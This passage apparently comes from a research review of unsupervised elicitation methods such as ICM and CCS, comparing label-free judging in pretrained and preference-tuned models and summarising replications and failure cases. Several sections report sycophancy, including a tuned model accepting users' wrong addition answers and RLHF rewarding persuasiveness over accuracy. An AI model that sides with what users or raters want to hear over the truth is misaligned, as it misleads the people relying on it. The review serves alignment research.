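| Alpaca | – | 65.5 | 65.2 | 68.0 |
| Author's gender | 80.5 | – | 77.0 | 79.7 |

On tasks with correct labels, ICM's labels brought the model within about a point of the accuracy it reached with the correct ones. CCS did far worse, with 67% on GSM8K, 63% on TruthfulQA and 53% on Alpaca. On Alpaca, ICM beat human labels by 2.5 points, or about 23 of the 933 test pairs. Each human training label came from a single annotator, while each test label was the majority of four, so the human training data was noisier than it had to be. People guessed an author's gender correctly only 60% of the time, but ICM still found labels that brought the model to almost 80%.

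ICM also beat tuned chat models on these tasks by a wide margin, but that is weak evidence about whether tuning hides knowledge, because the chat models answered zero-shot while the ICM models were trained on about 2,000 or more examples of the task. The GPT-4o column gives a fairer comparison, since Llama 3.1 8B was trained on each set of labels. GPT-4o is tuned and much more capable than Llama, yet Llama did worse with GPT-4o's labels than with ICM's. However, GPT-4o labelled each claim separately, by a majority of ten votes, while ICM could also use related claims.

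In the experiment closest to self-alignment, the pretrained version of Claude 4 Sonnet labelled which response in each of 5,000 pairs was more helpful, harmless and honest. The examples were too long to fit in one prompt, so Wen and colleagues split them into parts, fine-tuned the model on all but one part and had it relabel the part left out. They trained a reward model on the labels, then used it to train an assistant with reinforcement learning. On average, the assistant matched one trained with human-labelled data, though it did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code.

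A production reward model based on Claude 4 Opus did the scoring, so the result shows that the two assistants did about equally well by that model's standards. Tests of the reward models themselves favour human labels more. On RewardBench, the ICM reward model averaged 0.79, which beat one trained on 512 human labels but not one trained on 5,000. On two hard parts of the benchmark, most of the reward models did little better than chance, while the one trained on 5,000 human labels scored 0.66.

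### Concepts that don't stand out

Wen and colleagues also built a task that ICM was bound to fail. The task was to pick the better of two poems, and the poem that mentioned the sun always counted as better. ICM with Llama 70B did no better than chance. The model can obviously recognise the word "sun", but nothing in the task connects it with quality. In their terms, the concept isn't salient, meaning the model doesn't readily pick it up from the task.

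ICM therefore needs someone to name a concept that the model already understands. Wen and colleagues suggest combining ICM with Constitutional AI, so that people write the principles and ICM labels which response follows them better. People would still have to check that the model interprets each principle as they meant it.

### Replications and simpler methods

*Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* (Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, January 2026) examines which parts of ICM matter. Filling the prompt with randomly labeled examples closed 53–93% of the gap between zero-shot accuracy and accuracy with many correctly labeled examples. A simple loop that made the model's predictions from one pass consistent, then used them as examples for the next, closed 83–100%. Much of ICM's advantage over zero-shot prompting may therefore come from showing the model what kind of task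 it faces, and less from an elaborate search for correct labels.

ICM was hard to reproduce. With the official code and the original settings, label accuracy on Alpaca rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before ICM had labelled 256 claims. Stopping at the peak would require correct labels to identify it.

The TruthfulQA result is also flawed because the consistency rule in the code grouped answers to a question by whether they were actually true or false, so one obviously false answer could settle the labels of several others. This leak of the true labels may not explain much of the result, because Wen and colleagues found that ICM did only moderately worse on TruthfulQA without the consistency rule.

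The near-tie with correct labels disappeared with more data. When Shrivastava and colleagues raised the number of training examples from about 2,000 to about 30,000, accuracy with correct labels rose by around ten points. The label-free methods mostly didn't improve, and some fell almost to chance. They didn't run ICM at that size. They argue that larger sets of correct labels teach the model something new, which its own labels can't do.

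ICM had more success in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026), which applied it to moral judgements with four pretrained models. On everyday situations from the ETHICS benchmark, accuracy rose from 65% to 86% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 67% to 96% for Mistral 7B. On questions about which of two outcomes is more pleasant, it rose less, from 52% to 60% for Llama and from 49% to 60% for Mistral. The benchmark's answers are the judgements of English-speaking annotators in three countries, so the high scores show that a pretrained model has absorbed those annotators' conventions.

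Alizadeh and colleagues also report that ICM reduced errors on statements about the rights of different social groups to 4.1%, compared with 12.0% for the pretrained models and 9.9% for their chat versions. But the right response to all of these statements seems to be agreement. ICM has a known tendency to give every claim the same label, which would produce a perfect score here if that label were "agree".

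### When something else stands out more

*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava et al., 2026) tested label-free methods under less convenient conditions. It used pretrained Llama 3.1 models and tested CCS and other probes alongside the loop of repeated prompting, which replaced ICM and needs less compute.

The first tests added distractions to the prompts. When a character in the prompt agreed with one of two solutions to a GSM8K problem, chosen at random, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than ten points. Extra punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than five points, and a change of tense by less than two. On statements by politicians, the labels from nearly every method matched the speaker's political leaning better than they matched the facts, even though the task was to judge whether each statement was true.

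Next they changed the mix of examples. A developer who wants to catch malicious computer commands will have mostly harmless ones to learn from. When 99% or all of the training commands were harmless, no label-free method exceeded an AUROC of 0.75. The strategy that Christiano and colleagues analysed for the vault, training on easy cases and hoping the result carries over to hard ones, worked on one model but not the other. A probe trained with labels on a much easier task, comparing the sizes of numbers, reached 0.87 on Llama 3.1 70B but only 0.67 on the 8B model.

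Finally, they mixed solutions to mathematics problems with political value judgements that have no agreed answer. The methods were about as confident on the value judgements as on the mathematics, even when they ranked the solutions well.

Combining several methods helped in some cases but not reliably. Canavan and colleagues warn that such failures can go unnoticed, because these methods are most useful where nobody has correct labels to check them against.

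### Facts that models recognise but do not produce

CCS and ICM both need to be given candidate answers to evaluate. Most questions don't come with candidates, and a model may be able to identify a correct answer that it rarely or never generates.

In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) invented 150 facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, and fine-tuned eight models from four families on paraphrases of them. After each pass through the data, they tested whether a model could produce the fact and whether it could tell right versions from wrong ones. The difference between these two abilities is the factual generation-verification gap.

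Every model could recognize right answers before it could produce them. Recognition could be well above chance while the model produced almost no right answers, and the gap usually closed with more exposure. When training continued on unrelated facts, production collapsed and recognition declined more slowly. When the paraphrases changed to give a new answer, the models produced only the new answer but accepted both the old and new ones.

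Commercial models showed a similar pattern with real facts. When tested on the scores of basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 produced the right score 50% of the time, accepted the right score 80% of the time and rejected a wrong one 88% of the time. On song charts, models rejected a random song from the top ten more reliably than the song that had held the same position a week earlier or later.

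The basketball figures may overstate the gain from self-training because the experimenters made up the wrong scores in the test. If GPT 5.4 filtered its own answers and accepted 80% of the right ones and 12% of the wrong ones, the share of right answers would rise from 50% to 87%. But a model already finds its own wrong answers plausible, and if it accepted 60% of them, the share would rise only to 57%. This could be why Song and colleagues found almost no gap on factual questions when models judged their own answers. Davidson and colleagues didn't test self-improvement.

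More reasoning doesn't reliably help models express what they know. Calderon and colleagues found that thinking before answering recovered a substantial share of facts that models had encoded but failed to recall. Davidson and colleagues found that more reasoning effort hardly changed how often models produced the right fact. The two results may be compatible, because Calderon and colleagues compared thinking with no thinking, and a little reasoning could provide most of the benefit. Reasoning may also help less with sports scores and share prices, which offer few clues to reason from.

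*Inside-Out* shows that tuned models hold facts that their outputs don't reveal. It tested three instruction-tuned models on about 1,700 factual questions and defined knowledge as the share of right–wrong answer pairs that a scoring method ranks correctly. A classifier that read a model's activations ranked more pairs correctly than scores based on the model's output probabilities, including the probability it gave when asked to judge whether an answer was true. The relative gap averaged 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma.

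The extreme case, in which the right answer ranked first but the model never wrote it, occurred on 9% of the questions. Using the classifier to choose among sampled answers improved accuracy by a relative 12%. Accuracy would have improved by another 40% if the models had also sampled the answers that the classifier would have ranked first.

The classifier learned from about 2,000 questions with known answers, so the result is not self-elicitation. It does show that the knowledge is present after instruction tuning and that a few thousand labels can help find it. No one has shown that a model could find as much of it on its own.

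### What RLHF and DPO do to each limit

Four different things can stop a model from drawing out the truth without help, and preference training probably affects them in different ways.

Elicitation cannot recover a fact that a model never learned. RLHF and DPO add very little knowledge, because preference data mostly compares answers the model could already write. In experiments by Davidson and colleagues, training on unrelated facts made stored facts harder to produce. Preference training might do the same, but they didn't test RLHF or DPO.

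**The concept isn't salient.** Preference training should help with this, at least for the concepts it covers. A model trained on enough comparisons that favour poems about the sun would learn that the sun matters. In the tests of moral judgement, the chat versions of the Llama models scored about eight points higher zero-shot than the pretrained ones. Concepts that the preference data doesn't cover could become harder to elicit, because helpfulness and human approval would be more salient.

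A pretrained model absorbs common misconceptions from its training text, and its judgements will consistently repeat them. Preference training can correct some of these errors but adds the raters' own. On Alpaca, training on GPT-4o's labels worked no better than training on a single human's. Wen and colleagues suggest that the human data used to tune GPT-4o may limit its judgement.

**Another coherent answer fits equally well.** In this case the model represents the truth, but its representation of what people believe is just as consistent. Preference training is most likely to do harm here, since it rewards the answer that convinces the rater. Canavan and colleagues cite earlier work in which RLHF made models more convincing without making them more accurate. A DPO-tuned model's implicit reward has the same problem, because it scores an answer by what raters preferred.

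*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* gives an example of a tuned model going along with the user. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct judged whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was right, with a false-positive rate of 47.4%, although a model of this kind can surely add single digits. Training it with a description of how easily the rater could be swayed, then describing a strict rater at test time, lowered the rate to 21.6% on average over nine runs, but in three of those runs the model still went along with the user. The training rewards depended on the correct sums, so this method too needed outside information.

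### Is a pretrained model the better place to start?

A pretrained model is probably the better starting point for label-free judging, when developers have access to one. It hasn't yet learned to favour what raters like, and almost all the successes with ICM used pretrained models. Developers can then use the labels to train a reward model before any preference tuning, as in the Claude 4 Sonnet experiment.

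There is also a mathematical reason to expect ICM to gain less on some tuned models. It relies on the other labelled claims in the prompt to change the model's predictions. If they made no difference, the first part of its score would become

$$\alpha\sum_i\log P_\theta(y_i\mid x_i)$$

The highest-scoring labels would then be the model's zero-shot answers, except where removing contradictions required changes. Like *Step-On-Feet Tuning*, ICM therefore depends partly on a few-shot gap, which is small for many tuned models on some tasks.

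Removing contradictions from a model's answers can still help a lot. On GSM8K and Alpaca, Shrivastava and colleagues made pretrained models' zero-shot answers consistent, then fine-tuned the models on them, and got results nearly as good as training on correct labels. A tuned model usually starts with better zero-shot answers, so the same procedure might work well on it. The few-shot gap can also remain large where tuning has suppressed particular facts, as in the censored models.

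None of these studies ran the same label-free method on both a pretrained model and its tuned version. This experiment would be quick with Shrivastava and colleagues' simple loop, which labels 1,000 examples with a 70-billion-parameter model in about 40 minutes. The test should include some claims that most people get wrong, because those are the ones a direct translator and a human simulator would answer differently.
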